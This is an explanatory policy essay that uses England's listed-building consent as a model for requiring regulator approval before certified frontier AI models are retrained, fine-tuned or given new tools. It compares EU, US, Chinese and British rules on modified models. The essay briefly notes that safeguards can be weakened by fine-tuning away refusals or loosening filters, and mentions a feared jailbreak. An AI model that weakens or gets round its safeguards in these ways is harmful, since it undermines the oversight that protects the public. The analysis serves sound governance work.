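# Listed-building consent as a model for approving changes to certified frontier AI models

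## Listed-building consent and the AI rule modelled on it

Listed-building consent is the written permission a person in the United Kingdom needs before demolishing a listed building, or before altering or extending it in a way that affects its special interest, the architectural or historic qualities for which it was listed. Doing such work without consent is a crime. England has run the system in roughly its present form since 1968. The system is a possible template for regulating frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. After a regulator tests one of these models and certifies it for release, the developer can still retrain it, and sometimes other people can too. A rule modelled on listed-building consent would require them to get permission first.

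### What listing is

The Secretary of State for Culture, Media and Sport decides whether to list a building in England, on advice from Historic England, the public body for the historic environment. *Listed buildings* (Bowdler, 2017), written from inside Historic England, reported that ministers followed that advice 99.8% of the time. *Listing in England* (O'Brien, 2026) reports only about 1,000 applications a year across all types of heritage protection, which typically lead to about 220 recommendations to list.

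Under the government's *Principles of selection for Listed Buildings* (2025), a building can qualify through architectural interest, meaning importance in design, decoration or craftsmanship. It can also qualify through historic interest if it illustrates an important part of the nation's history or has well-documented links with nationally important people or events. Any building from before 1700 that keeps a significant proportion of its original fabric is likely to qualify. Selection is stricter for later periods, and a building less than thirty years old normally has to be of outstanding quality. The term "building" is broad, and Bowdler's examples include Salisbury Cathedral, a hennery-piggery at Sedbergh and 2,575 telephone kiosks.

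The list has three grades. Grade I is for buildings of exceptional special interest, Grade II* for particularly important buildings of more than special interest, and Grade II for buildings of special interest. Rushmoor Borough Council's *Nationally listed buildings* puts 2.5% of listed buildings at Grade I and 5.8% at Grade II*, which leaves more than nine in ten at Grade II. The council describes all grades as "equally protected", which is true of the duty to ask for consent, but the level of scrutiny varies. Bowdler explains that a local authority must consult Historic England on any application for a Grade I or II* building, but for Grade II only where the owner proposes some demolition.

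The government's planning dataset, *Listed building*, showed 382,233 listed buildings in June 2026. That figure is better treated as a count of list entries, because one entry can cover a whole terrace, such as the Royal Crescent in Bath. Nobody knows the number of separate buildings.

### From notice to consent

Parliament began protecting prehistoric monuments in 1882 but for decades did not protect occupied houses. Bombing in the Second World War changed that. According to Historic England's *History of Listing*, the government appointed 300 architects to list the historic buildings in each area, so that officials handling air-raid damage would know which to repair or salvage. An Act of 1944 gave ministers the power to make a similar national list, and the Town and Country Planning Act 1947 made listing part of the new planning system. The first survey took nearly 25 years and produced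 120,000 entries.

For its first two decades the list protected very little. Timothy Cantell, a planner and co-founder of the campaign group SAVE, describes the procedure in a 2018 Designing Buildings article, *Town and Country Planning Act 1968*. An owner who wanted to demolish a listed building had to give the local authority two months' notice. The authority could then allow the demolition or make a building preservation order, which the minister had to confirm. Doing nothing counted as acceptance. Even after an order was confirmed, the owner could apply to demolish and could appeal to the minister against a refusal.

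Authorities mostly did nothing. By 1964 they had made 344 orders covering 1,233 buildings, or about twenty orders a year. Compensation rules deterred many of them, and some wanted the redevelopment themselves. In Bath, for example, the council was determined to rebuild part of the High Street, so nobody tried to stop the 1964 demolition of number 24, a listed early eighteenth-century house with a fine staircase. The best-known loss was the Euston Arch, the monumental entrance to a London railway station. The British Transport Commission gave notice in 1960, the London County Council raised no objection provided the arch was rebuilt elsewhere, and the minister declined to intervene. The arch was demolished in 1962 and has never been rebuilt.

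Lord Kennet, a junior housing minister, got the law changed after what he recalled as an eight-month fight with his own civil servants. Section 40 of the *Town and Country Planning Act 1968* introduced the term "listed building consent" and required owners to apply for it instead of just giving notice of work. In practice, they also had to explain why the work was necessary. If the authority did not reply, the work could not start. Some MPs thought this unjust. Sir Derek Walker-Smith called the powers "probably wrong and inequitable" because an owner had no right of appeal or even of representation when the government listed the property.

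Fewer listed buildings were lost each year after the new system began. The ministry told Kennet, after first saying that it had no figure, that 400 had been lost in 1966. The number was 266 in 1969, the system's first full year, and 161 in 1982, although the list had grown by almost 100,000 entries in the previous ten years. An article in Context (2026), the journal of the Institute of Historic Building Conservation, reports applications for complete demolition rather than losses, and these fell from 693 in 1979 to about four last year. Cantell thinks that public opinion and the campaigning of heritage bodies brought about the fall, but that it would not have happened without the Act. That seems right, and it matters to anyone copying the rule for AI, because the new statute would lack the public affection for old buildings that helped to make the original effective.

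### The rule in the 1990 Act

The law now sits in the *Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990*, and three consecutive sections hold the core of it.

Under section 7, no person may, without authorisation, carry out works to demolish a listed building, or to alter or extend it "in any manner which would affect its character" as a building of special interest, or cause such works to be carried out. This applies to builders and tenants as well as owners. Alterations and extensions need consent only if they would affect the building's character. An owner who removes a Georgian staircase will therefore have reason to apply, but one who replaces a cracked pane with matching glass usually won't. Section 7 doesn't list which works need consent, so the owner must judge first whether to apply, at some risk.

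Under section 8, an alteration or extension is authorised only if the local planning authority or the Secretary of State has granted written consent and the works follow the terms and conditions of that consent. Consent therefore does not cover works that depart from the approved drawings. Before demolition, the owner must also notify a national recording body and normally allow it at least a month's access to record the building. Section 8 also lets an authority grant consent for keeping works already carried out without permission. Such consent authorises the works only from the day it is granted, so it does not make the original act lawful.

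Section 9 makes it an offence to contravene section 7, and a separate offence to breach a condition of a consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A narrow defence covers works that were urgently necessary for safety or health, or to preserve the building.

### How often authorities say yes

Authorities approve most requests for listed-building consent. Historic England's *Planning Statistics* records about 25,600 decisions on alterations and extensions in England in 2023/24, and authorities granted consent in 92% of them, compared with 86% for ordinary planning permission. Listed-building consent has had the higher approval rate every year since 2000/01, while the number of decisions has fallen by 16% over the same period. *Consent orders for listed buildings* (Smith, 2026) repeats these figures but calls them applications, whereas Historic England counts decisions.

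The 92% approval rate implies only about 2,000 refusals a year, but much of the rule's effect is probably on schemes that owners drop or redraw before applying. An owner who expects a refusal has good reason not to apply, and Bowdler says that an experienced architect or agent should be able to head off proposals unlikely to win consent. The published figures cannot show how many such schemes there are.

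The high approval rate also fits listing's declared purpose. *PPG Historic Environment* (2019), the government's planning guidance, defines conservation as "an active process of maintenance and managing change", and Historic England's *Mother of all planning acts* credits the 1968 Act with giving listing the "teeth" to manage change well. Bowdler says listing was never meant to "pickle buildings". He points to the listed Wembley Stadium, which its owners demolished to make way for a larger one, and to the rebuilding of St Pancras and King's Cross stations. Listing guarantees that somebody other than the owner considers a change before it happens.

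### How a released AI model changes

An AI model in public use changes more often than a house does, and in more ways. A developer can alter the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how it responds, or the ordinary software around them that passes users' messages in and sends answers out.

Model A is an invented example of a certified frontier model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. The most drastic change its developer can make is to retrain it, either from scratch or by continuing the original training on a large body of new data. Retraining may change every weight and may give the model abilities it lacked before.

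Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller scale. The developer provides examples of the responses it wants, or a way of scoring responses, and a training program gradually adjusts the weights to make the preferred responses more likely. Fine-tuning need not change most of the weights. In one common method, low-rank adaptation, the program leaves a large grid of weights W unchanged and learns two thin grids, U and V, whose product is added to W when the model runs. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If U has 8 columns and V has 8 rows, together they hold 160,000 numbers, or 0.16% as many. A correction of that size can still change how a model behaves across a wide range of subjects, including some that do not appear in the training examples.

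Other changes do not alter the weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and rewriting one paragraph of it can make the model cautious or compliant. Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check requests and answers and block some of them. A developer can loosen a filter by changing a single threshold. Tools let a model act outside the conversation, for instance by searching the web, running code or sending email. With a code-running tool, Model A can do things that it could otherwise only describe.

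Released models may also be changed by downstream modifiers, which are people or companies other than the original developer. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are published. A developer that keeps the weights private may still sell fine-tuning as a service, and business customers routinely write their own system prompts and connect their own tools.

### The gap between certificate and model, and a rule to close it

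Suppose a regulator tests Model A in January with one system prompt, one set of filters and no tools. The certificate covers that exact combination of model and surrounding software. In February the developer fine-tunes the model to refuse fewer harmless requests. In April it rewrites the system prompt for a new kind of customer, and in May it adds a tool that runs code. Meanwhile, a software company fine-tunes its own copy on legal documents. Each change looks minor to the people making it, but by June nobody is using the version the regulator tested, and the certificate is still in force. The June versions may well be safer than the January one, but the January tests are no longer good evidence either way.

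A rule modelled on sections 7 to 9 would prohibit anyone from putting into use an altered version of a certified frontier model, or causing another person to do so, if the alteration would affect the safety properties for which the regulator certified the model. The regulator could allow such an alteration by giving written consent beforehand, and the alteration would have to comply with the terms and conditions of that consent. Other alterations would need no consent. The regulator could also grant advance permission, a single consent covering a described class of future changes. Breaching the rule or a condition would be an offence, with a defence for urgent changes made for safety.

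The wording differs from section 7 in one respect. Section 7 applies as soon as building work starts, because an authority can judge a new staircase from drawings. Nobody can judge a fine-tuned model as confidently from a plan of the fine-tuning. The developer has to make the altered model before anyone can test it, so the rule has to apply to the model's use and not to experiments on private copies.

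The rule also follows the 1968 system rather than the 1947 one by requiring consent rather than only notice. Notice is less work, and for AI it is the obvious compromise. But a regulator that only receives notices is in much the same position as local authorities before 1968. It must spot the change that matters, build a case and act before the deadline, and if it is short of staff or unwilling, the change goes through. Requiring consent shifts the burden of a regulator's delays onto the applicant, and that burden could be far heavier for AI than for buildings. England has about one decision a year for every fifteen entries on the list, while Model A's developer changed it three times in five months.

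No legislature is known to have proposed a consent rule of this kind for frontier models, though some existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, attach duties to changes in AI systems. The analogy with listed buildings has at least one weakness. The law protects a listed building because people value it as it stands, whereas certification exists to protect people from what a model might do. Heritage law's preference for keeping the existing fabric therefore has no obvious place in the AI rule. A better candidate for borrowing is the procedure, in which someone other than the person making the change examines it beforehand and can attach conditions or refuse.

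## What present law requires when a released AI model is changed

Under present law in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, neither Model A's developer nor the software company that fine-tuned its own copy would have needed permission to make its changes, though the developer might have had weaker duties.

The weakest duty is disclosure. The developer must publish information about the changed model or give it to an official, and can then release the model. A stronger duty is fresh assessment. The developer must retest the changed model and satisfy itself that the model still complies, sometimes before release, but nobody else has to agree. Prior approval, which listed-building consent requires, is stronger still. So far, general-purpose models need it only at first release, and only in China and, by one account, the United States.

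### Disclosure in the American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has an explicit rule for modified models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report sets out the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Publishing the report on the developer's website satisfies the requirement, and no state official has to read it first.

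The Act does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Model A's developer would therefore set its own threshold. California's attorney general could still argue in court that a particular change was substantial, but would have no statutory test to rely on. The owner of a listed building also makes the first judgment about whether to apply for consent, but uses a standard that Parliament wrote.

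The software company would have no obligations under California's Act, which applies to a developer that has itself used, or plans to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on a model. Fine-tuning on legal documents needs a tiny fraction of that.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators rewrote it in early 2026 to resemble California's law, so it probably treats modified versions in much the same way. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Because the audits are scheduled yearly rather than triggered by changes to a model, a version of Model A released in February could be in use for most of a year before an auditor looked at the decisions behind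 it.

### Fresh assessment of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. Its strictest rules for systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a regulated product. Before selling one, the provider (the company legally responsible for it) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does this check itself.

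Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system is on the market or in service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. If someone other than the provider makes the change, that person becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on this duty.

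*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the fullest explanation of these articles. It was published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The paper traces the definition to ordinary EU product law, which treats a machine as new if someone has rebuilt it into something more hazardous. In the reassessment, the provider can reuse tests and documents for whatever the change did not affect.

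One of CERRE's examples is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video, that is very likely a substantial modification. CERRE cannot give a firm answer if the retailer only retrains the system each year on the latest applications, slightly shifting its accuracy between demographic groups, or lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. The answer is also unclear if the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one. Much depends on what the first assessment anticipated, which gives providers a reason to write it broadly so that later changes count as planned.

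In a second example, one AI system scores hospital patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its scores under a plan it declared in advance. The alarms may then work less well, although nobody has changed the alarm system and neither vendor has made a substantial modification. A rule applied to one product at a time will miss this problem, and frontier models increasingly work inside chains of other software.

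The definition fits general-purpose models badly because it compares a changed system with an assessed one. Model A, offered as a general assistant, has never had a conformity assessment and has no single intended purpose, so there is nothing to compare the June version with. The purpose test also gives perverse results. If personnel staff start using an unchanged assistant to compare candidates, its purpose may have become high-risk. Yet the developer could greatly increase the model's abilities without altering its purpose, because the purpose was already almost anything. Tools make this worse because, as CERRE points out, an assistant able to plan and act across a company's systems may gradually take on high-risk work that no person chose to give it.

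A consent rule with a certified version would at least supply the missing baseline. The EU has meanwhile postponed the high-risk regime until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The Commission had not issued its guidance on substantial modification when CERRE's paper appeared in June 2026.

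### The one-third rule for downstream modifiers

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models already applies. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and Model A's training took 3 × 10²⁶, thirty times that threshold.

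The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

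The Commission chose a relative threshold because the computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (weights) multiplied by the number of training examples. If N is the number of parameters, D the original number of examples and d the number in the modification, the ratio is

(N × d) / (N × D) = d / D.

Very roughly, a modifier exceeds the threshold by training the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer used. By design, the model's size doesn't matter, because a fixed threshold would catch small modifications of large models.

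For Model A the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. If a modifier does not know how much computation training the original model took and cannot estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk falls to a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify Model A. That is less than 2% of the computation used to train the model and well below the 10²⁶ threshold, but the company still becomes a provider if the developer has kept the training figure secret and the company cannot estimate it.

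The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion for treating a modifier as a provider, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents this as a benefit, because most people who fine-tune models avoid a provider's duties. However, the threshold is only an indicator. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, interprets it as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment. On that reading, a modification well below the threshold could still make someone a provider if it changed the model enough, though people seem unlikely to volunteer for that status.

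A modifier who crosses the threshold has lighter documentation duties than the original developer, because it must document only the modification and the data used for it. The FAQ stresses this limit, but the modifier of a model like Model A has further duties. The guidelines presume that a modified version of a systemic-risk model also carries systemic risk, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the duties of evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and security. It must also comply immediately, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* points out, whereas providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027.

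When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it may be unclear who the modifier is. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. If Model A's developer keeps the weights on its own servers, changes a customer orders there might count as the developer's.

The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has had the power to enforce these duties, including through fines, since August 2, 2026.

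### The developer's own changes

The one-third rule does not apply to the original developer. In the Commission's view, a model begins with its large pre-training run, the main training on a great mass of data. Any further training or changes by the developer, before or after release, produce the same model, however much computation they use, unless the developer starts a new pre-training run. The developer of Model A could therefore use five times the 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations that would make an outsider the provider of a new model, and the result would still be Model A.

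The Commission had considered a stricter rule. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, an Irish law firm's account of the draft, describes a presumption that a developer's own modification above the one-third threshold also produced a distinct model, which would need its own documentation and, where relevant, its own assessment of systemic risk. The final text dropped this presumption, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's comparison of the two versions, confirms that the threshold now applies only to downstream actors. An older model therefore presumably keeps its grace period until August 2027 even if its developer continues to train it.

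Developers compress models, merge their weights and train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, so it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission therefore treats them all as one model, which also keeps the developer's duties in force throughout that model's life. The developer must keep the documentation current and assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough work at intervals and before key decisions. But there is no fixed event, like an application for consent, at which someone outside the company has to look at a change.

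The guidelines contain one such event, for an unusual case. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ operations can argue to the Commission that the model nevertheless poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, its decision will require the developer to notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse the decision. This is closer to a certificate with conditions than anything else in the EU's model rules, but it covers only models that the Commission has exempted from the stricter regime.

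### When a safety report needs updating

For most frontier developers, the practical details are in the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Each signatory gives the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for these models, a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable.

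Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update that report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. Further training that changes the model's capabilities can do this, and so can new tools, new kinds of use or a serious incident. If the developer changed the model deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before putting the changed version on the market. The AI Office then gets the update within five business days. For its most capable models the developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

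Model A's code-running tool would very likely require an update, though the new system prompt might not. The February fine-tuning is harder to judge. The developer meant the model to refuse fewer harmless requests, but nobody will know whether it also refuses fewer harmful ones until someone tests it. The developer would have to decide whether it had "reasonable grounds" before running the tests most likely to provide them.

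This is the EU's strongest duty on changes to general-purpose models, and probably the most useful starting point for a drafter. It applies to the particular change, covers tools as well as weights, and requires the developer to do the work before release. A consent rule would also require the AI Office, or some other body, to agree to the change. At present the developer can release the changed model while the AI Office is still waiting for the report.

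### Filing in China

China is stricter at first release. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider of a service offered to the public that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Officials test models before accepting a filing, so in practice the provider needs approval to launch.

The written rules are looser about later changes and do not require a second approval for a major update. A provider must amend its filing within ten working days after the filed information changes, so notice can come after the change. A 2024 technical standard also calls on providers to repeat their own security assessment after an important update. Practice may be stricter, because officials could treat a major new version as a new service. The rules do not define how large an update must be to count as one.

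### Executive Order 14409 and licensing in practice

The United States has no federal statute on changes to frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The access period therefore ends at the first limited release, which may come well before the public one.

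Under section 3(c), the order cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It has no provision for changes to models already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that coverage will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also mentions earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave a federal institute access to major new models before and after release, which at least allowed for testing models already in use.

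The first commentators disagreed about what was wrong with the order. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had created the framework for a workable regime but failed to make it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that the order rested on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

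Events soon gave Heath's worry more weight. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company responded by disabling both models for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that they seemed to fear a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards. According to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Fable 5 returned on July 1 after nationality checks were introduced, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved organisations. On June 26 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the release. On July 8 Axios reported that the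 administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps add up to licensing. In his account, officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can have the model, and no developer will treat a request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had still not published it in October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered, as Conner observed in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

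Conner is right that a request is hard to refuse when the official making it has just shut down a competitor's product. But the arrangement has no published criteria, formal decision or right of appeal, which are most of what makes a licence usable. Conner wants Congress to supply these and a power to restrict a model temporarily. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI would have to go back to the government before fine-tuning GPT-5.6. The Anthropic episode is closer to the English system before 1968. The government stepped in because of what it had learned about the safeguards, and there is no sign that Anthropic had altered the models after release.

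A formal American consent rule would probably need an Act of Congress, because an agency relying on its existing powers would immediately run into the limits on its rulemaking. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, considers approval regulation sound policy but identifies those limits as the largest obstacle to it.

### A British proposal to license modifications

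Britain has listed-building consent but no statute on frontier models. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated AI bill. A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

The closest proposal to consent before modification is in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short paper from about 2025 by the campaign group ControlAI. It proposes turning the government's AI Security Institute into an independent regulator with three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for models above 10²⁵ operations, and large data centres would need a compute licence. An application licence would cover developers who build on a licensed model, to make sure that "modifications to approved AI models remain compliant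 with safety regulations". The regulator would automatically approve applications with "no significant capability upgrades".

Under this scheme the software company would need an application licence for its legal version of Model A, and would probably get it automatically. The application licence is for people building on a licensed model, and the paper does not explain whether Model A's own developer would also need one to fine-tune the model after release, or whether the original training licence would cover the change. It also does not explain who decides that an upgrade is insignificant. If the applicant decides, automatic approval requires little more than a filing.

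The larger difficulty is that the test is capability. A developer can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, by training it to refuse less or by loosening a filter. Model A could already be capable of helping with a cyberattack but refuse to do so. A fine-tune that removed the refusals would add no capability, so on a literal reading ControlAI's regulator would have to approve it automatically.

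## Who has to ask, and who decides

A consent rule has to specify who needs consent and who can give it. In England, anyone who alters a listed building needs consent, and the local council decides. In the United States, a federal review binds only federal agencies, while local laws bind owners. Some English churches approve their own alterations under government supervision. A drafter could adapt any of these arrangements for AI, but the results would be very different.

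### England's duty on everyone

If a builder removes a Georgian staircase on the owner's instructions without listed-building consent, both of them breach section 7 of the 1990 Act. Not knowing that the building is listed is no defence, according to *Heritage protection legislation and policy explained*, guidance from the Society for the Protection of Ancient Buildings (SPAB). The owner also cannot argue that the council would have agreed if asked. The duty to get consent is the same for a cottage and a country house, and applying has traditionally been free.

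The local planning authority, usually the district or borough council, decides the application. On certain applications it must consult Historic England and the national amenity societies, which are voluntary bodies such as SPAB, but it can reject their advice. An applicant can appeal against a refusal to the Secretary of State, who can also take over an application from the council. A council that wants to alter its own listed town hall has to apply to the Secretary of State, so it does not decide its own application. Government departments were exempt until 2006 but now have to apply.

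In the AI version, too, if a customer orders a fine-tune of Model A and the developer carries it out on its own servers, both would need to be sure that consent existed. A single national regulator would be enough to decide applications. There is no reason to involve local councils, because a model is not in any one district.

The split between deciding and advising is worth keeping. A regulator could decide applications after taking advice from a technical institute that had tested the altered model. If the regulator had to publish that advice, it could still overrule the testers, but only publicly. ControlAI's plan to turn the AI Security Institute into the regulator would end this split, because the same body would run the tests and weigh the results against commercial and political pressure.

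### The National Register and private owners

The National Register of Historic Places is the US federal government's list of places worth preserving. Congress set it up in 1966, and the National Park Service keeps it. It has roughly 100,000 entries. A private owner who uses private money and needs no federal permit can alter or demolish a building on the Register without asking any federal official, although many Americans believe that listing prevents this. State or local law may still stop the work.

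The US National Register of Historic Places works mostly through incentives. Owners of income-producing buildings can claim a federal tax credit worth 20% of the cost of an approved rehabilitation. Private owners can also block a listing by objecting to it, which English owners cannot do.

An AI register of this kind would record which frontier models a regulator had tested and perhaps reward developers who kept them close to the tested version. This could help buyers, but Model A's developer could make all its changes from February to May without asking anyone, and the model would stay on the register.

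### Section 106 review, step by step

Listing does have one legal effect, on the federal government. Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act requires a federal agency to take account of a project's effects on historic places before spending money on the project or issuing a permit for it. The requirement covers the agency's own building work, projects it helps fund and private projects that need its approval. It applies to places eligible for the Register as well as those already on it. The detailed procedure is in federal regulations, 36 CFR Part 800.

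Suppose an agency wants to replace a 1910 post office with a modern office block.

1. The agency decides whether the project is an "undertaking", meaning one with federal involvement of the kinds just described, and whether it is the sort of activity that could affect historic places. If it could not, the review ends there. Otherwise the agency contacts the state historic preservation officer, a state official who advises on such projects, and finds out who else should take part, such as Native American tribes, the local government and preservation groups.

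2. The agency defines the area that the project could affect and looks for historic places inside it. If it finds none, or concludes that the project would not affect them, it sends its reasons to the state officer, who has 30 days to object.

3. If the project would affect a historic place, the agency judges whether the effect is adverse. An adverse effect is one that diminishes the integrity of the features that qualify the place for the Register, including its design, materials and setting. Demolishing the post office clearly would. Where the agency finds no adverse effect, the state officer again has 30 days to respond, and the agency can treat silence as agreement.

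4. The agency consults the others about ways to avoid, reduce or compensate for the harm. It might keep the façade, move the new block or pay for a detailed record of the old building. It must also notify the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation, a federal body, which may join the talks. The usual outcome is a signed memorandum of agreement, and the agency then has to carry out the project on those terms.

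5. If the talks fail, the Advisory Council sends its comments to the head of the agency, normally within 45 days. The head must consider them personally and document the decision. After that the agency can demolish the post office.

The state officer and the Advisory Council therefore have no veto. Courts have called Section 106 a "stop, look and listen" provision, and an agency that has completed the review can go ahead with the project. The duty still has some force. A court can halt a project if the agency skipped the review, and many agencies would rather sign an agreement than have their head explain publicly why they rejected the Council's advice. The law also normally requires an agency to refuse a federal grant or permit to an applicant who deliberately damaged a historic place to avoid the review.

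For AI, the natural trigger would be a government purchase or grant. Suppose a federal agency uses Model A to answer public questions about benefits, and the developer offers the agency the May version, which can run code. Before accepting the update, the agency would have to identify what had changed, ask a federal testing body to comment, hear from groups that represent claimants, and record its reasons. It could accept the update against the testing body's advice.

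Such a rule would be easier to introduce than a general consent rule, because a government can set conditions for its own suppliers without licensing the whole industry. It would also bind companies that want the contract, whereas the framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. But it would miss most of the problem, because the developer could still sell the May version to everyone else without review. An agency may also sign one contract and then receive dozens of updates under it, so the rule would have to treat each significant update as a new decision by the agency. Otherwise, the rule would cover only the model that the agency first bought.

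### The East Wing

The National Historic Preservation Act, including Section 106, does not apply to the White House, the Capitol, the Supreme Court building or their grounds. Presidents have usually shown major plans to two other federal bodies, the National Capital Planning Commission and the Commission of Fine Arts, but a review that begins too late cannot protect a building.

On July 31, 2025, the White House announced that it would build a privately funded ballroom on the site of the East Wing. In September, the planning commission's chairman, who also worked for the president, said the commission reviewed construction but not demolition. Crews started demolishing the wing in October. On October 21, the National Trust for Historic Preservation (2025), a nonprofit that Congress chartered in 1949, asked the Park Service and both commissions to stop the demolition and begin reviews. According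 to its later court complaint, it got no reply. Demolition was complete by December, and the administration presented its ballroom plans to the commissions in January 2026.

The Trust sued in December, and the judge declined to order an emergency halt to construction. In February 2026 he refused a longer halt because the Trust's administrative and constitutional claims failed (Law360, *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service*). The Trust filed a new motion a week later. Its best argument relied on a federal statute that has little to do with heritage law and forbids any building on federal parkland in Washington without "express authority of Congress", which Congress had not given. On March 31 the judge halted most work above ground. An appeals court suspended his order in April while it considered the case, then upheld the order on August 7, writing that each president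 is "a temporary tenant, not the owner" (quoted in Fixsen, 2026, *Construction on Trump's White House ballroom must stop, court rules*).

By then the administration was describing the project as 65% complete and "beyond the point of no return", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump admin says White House ballroom 'beyond the point of no return'* (2026). On August 31 the Supreme Court let the work continue. In *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), the five-justice majority held that the Trust probably lacked standing, meaning that it could not show the concrete injury needed to sue in federal court. They did not rule on whether the project was legal. The Trust had relied on one member, an architectural historian who regularly walks past the White House and would have to look at the new building. The majority treated her complaint as distaste. Chief Justice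 Roberts, writing for the four dissenters, called the construction "likely unlawful" and pointed out that earlier cases had recognised a person's wish to see a particular animal as an interest that could support standing.

The case is still open. The administration petitioned the Court on November 5. It wants the August order made permanent without further litigation, according to Law360's *Trump Asks High Court To Make Ballroom Decision Permanent*. EconoTimes' *Miles Taylor Says Congress Could Challenge $600 Million Ballroom Project* (2026) reports that construction was continuing on December 1. Democrats take control of Congress in January and can then hold hearings and demand documents, but *Trump's ballroom could face even more pressure* (Gibbs, 2026) notes that this would not immediately stop the work.

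The body in charge needs jurisdiction over the earliest step that matters, because splitting demolition from construction let the administration finish the irreversible part before any review. An AI rule would have the same gap if it required review of a model's public launch but not of its earlier release to selected customers.

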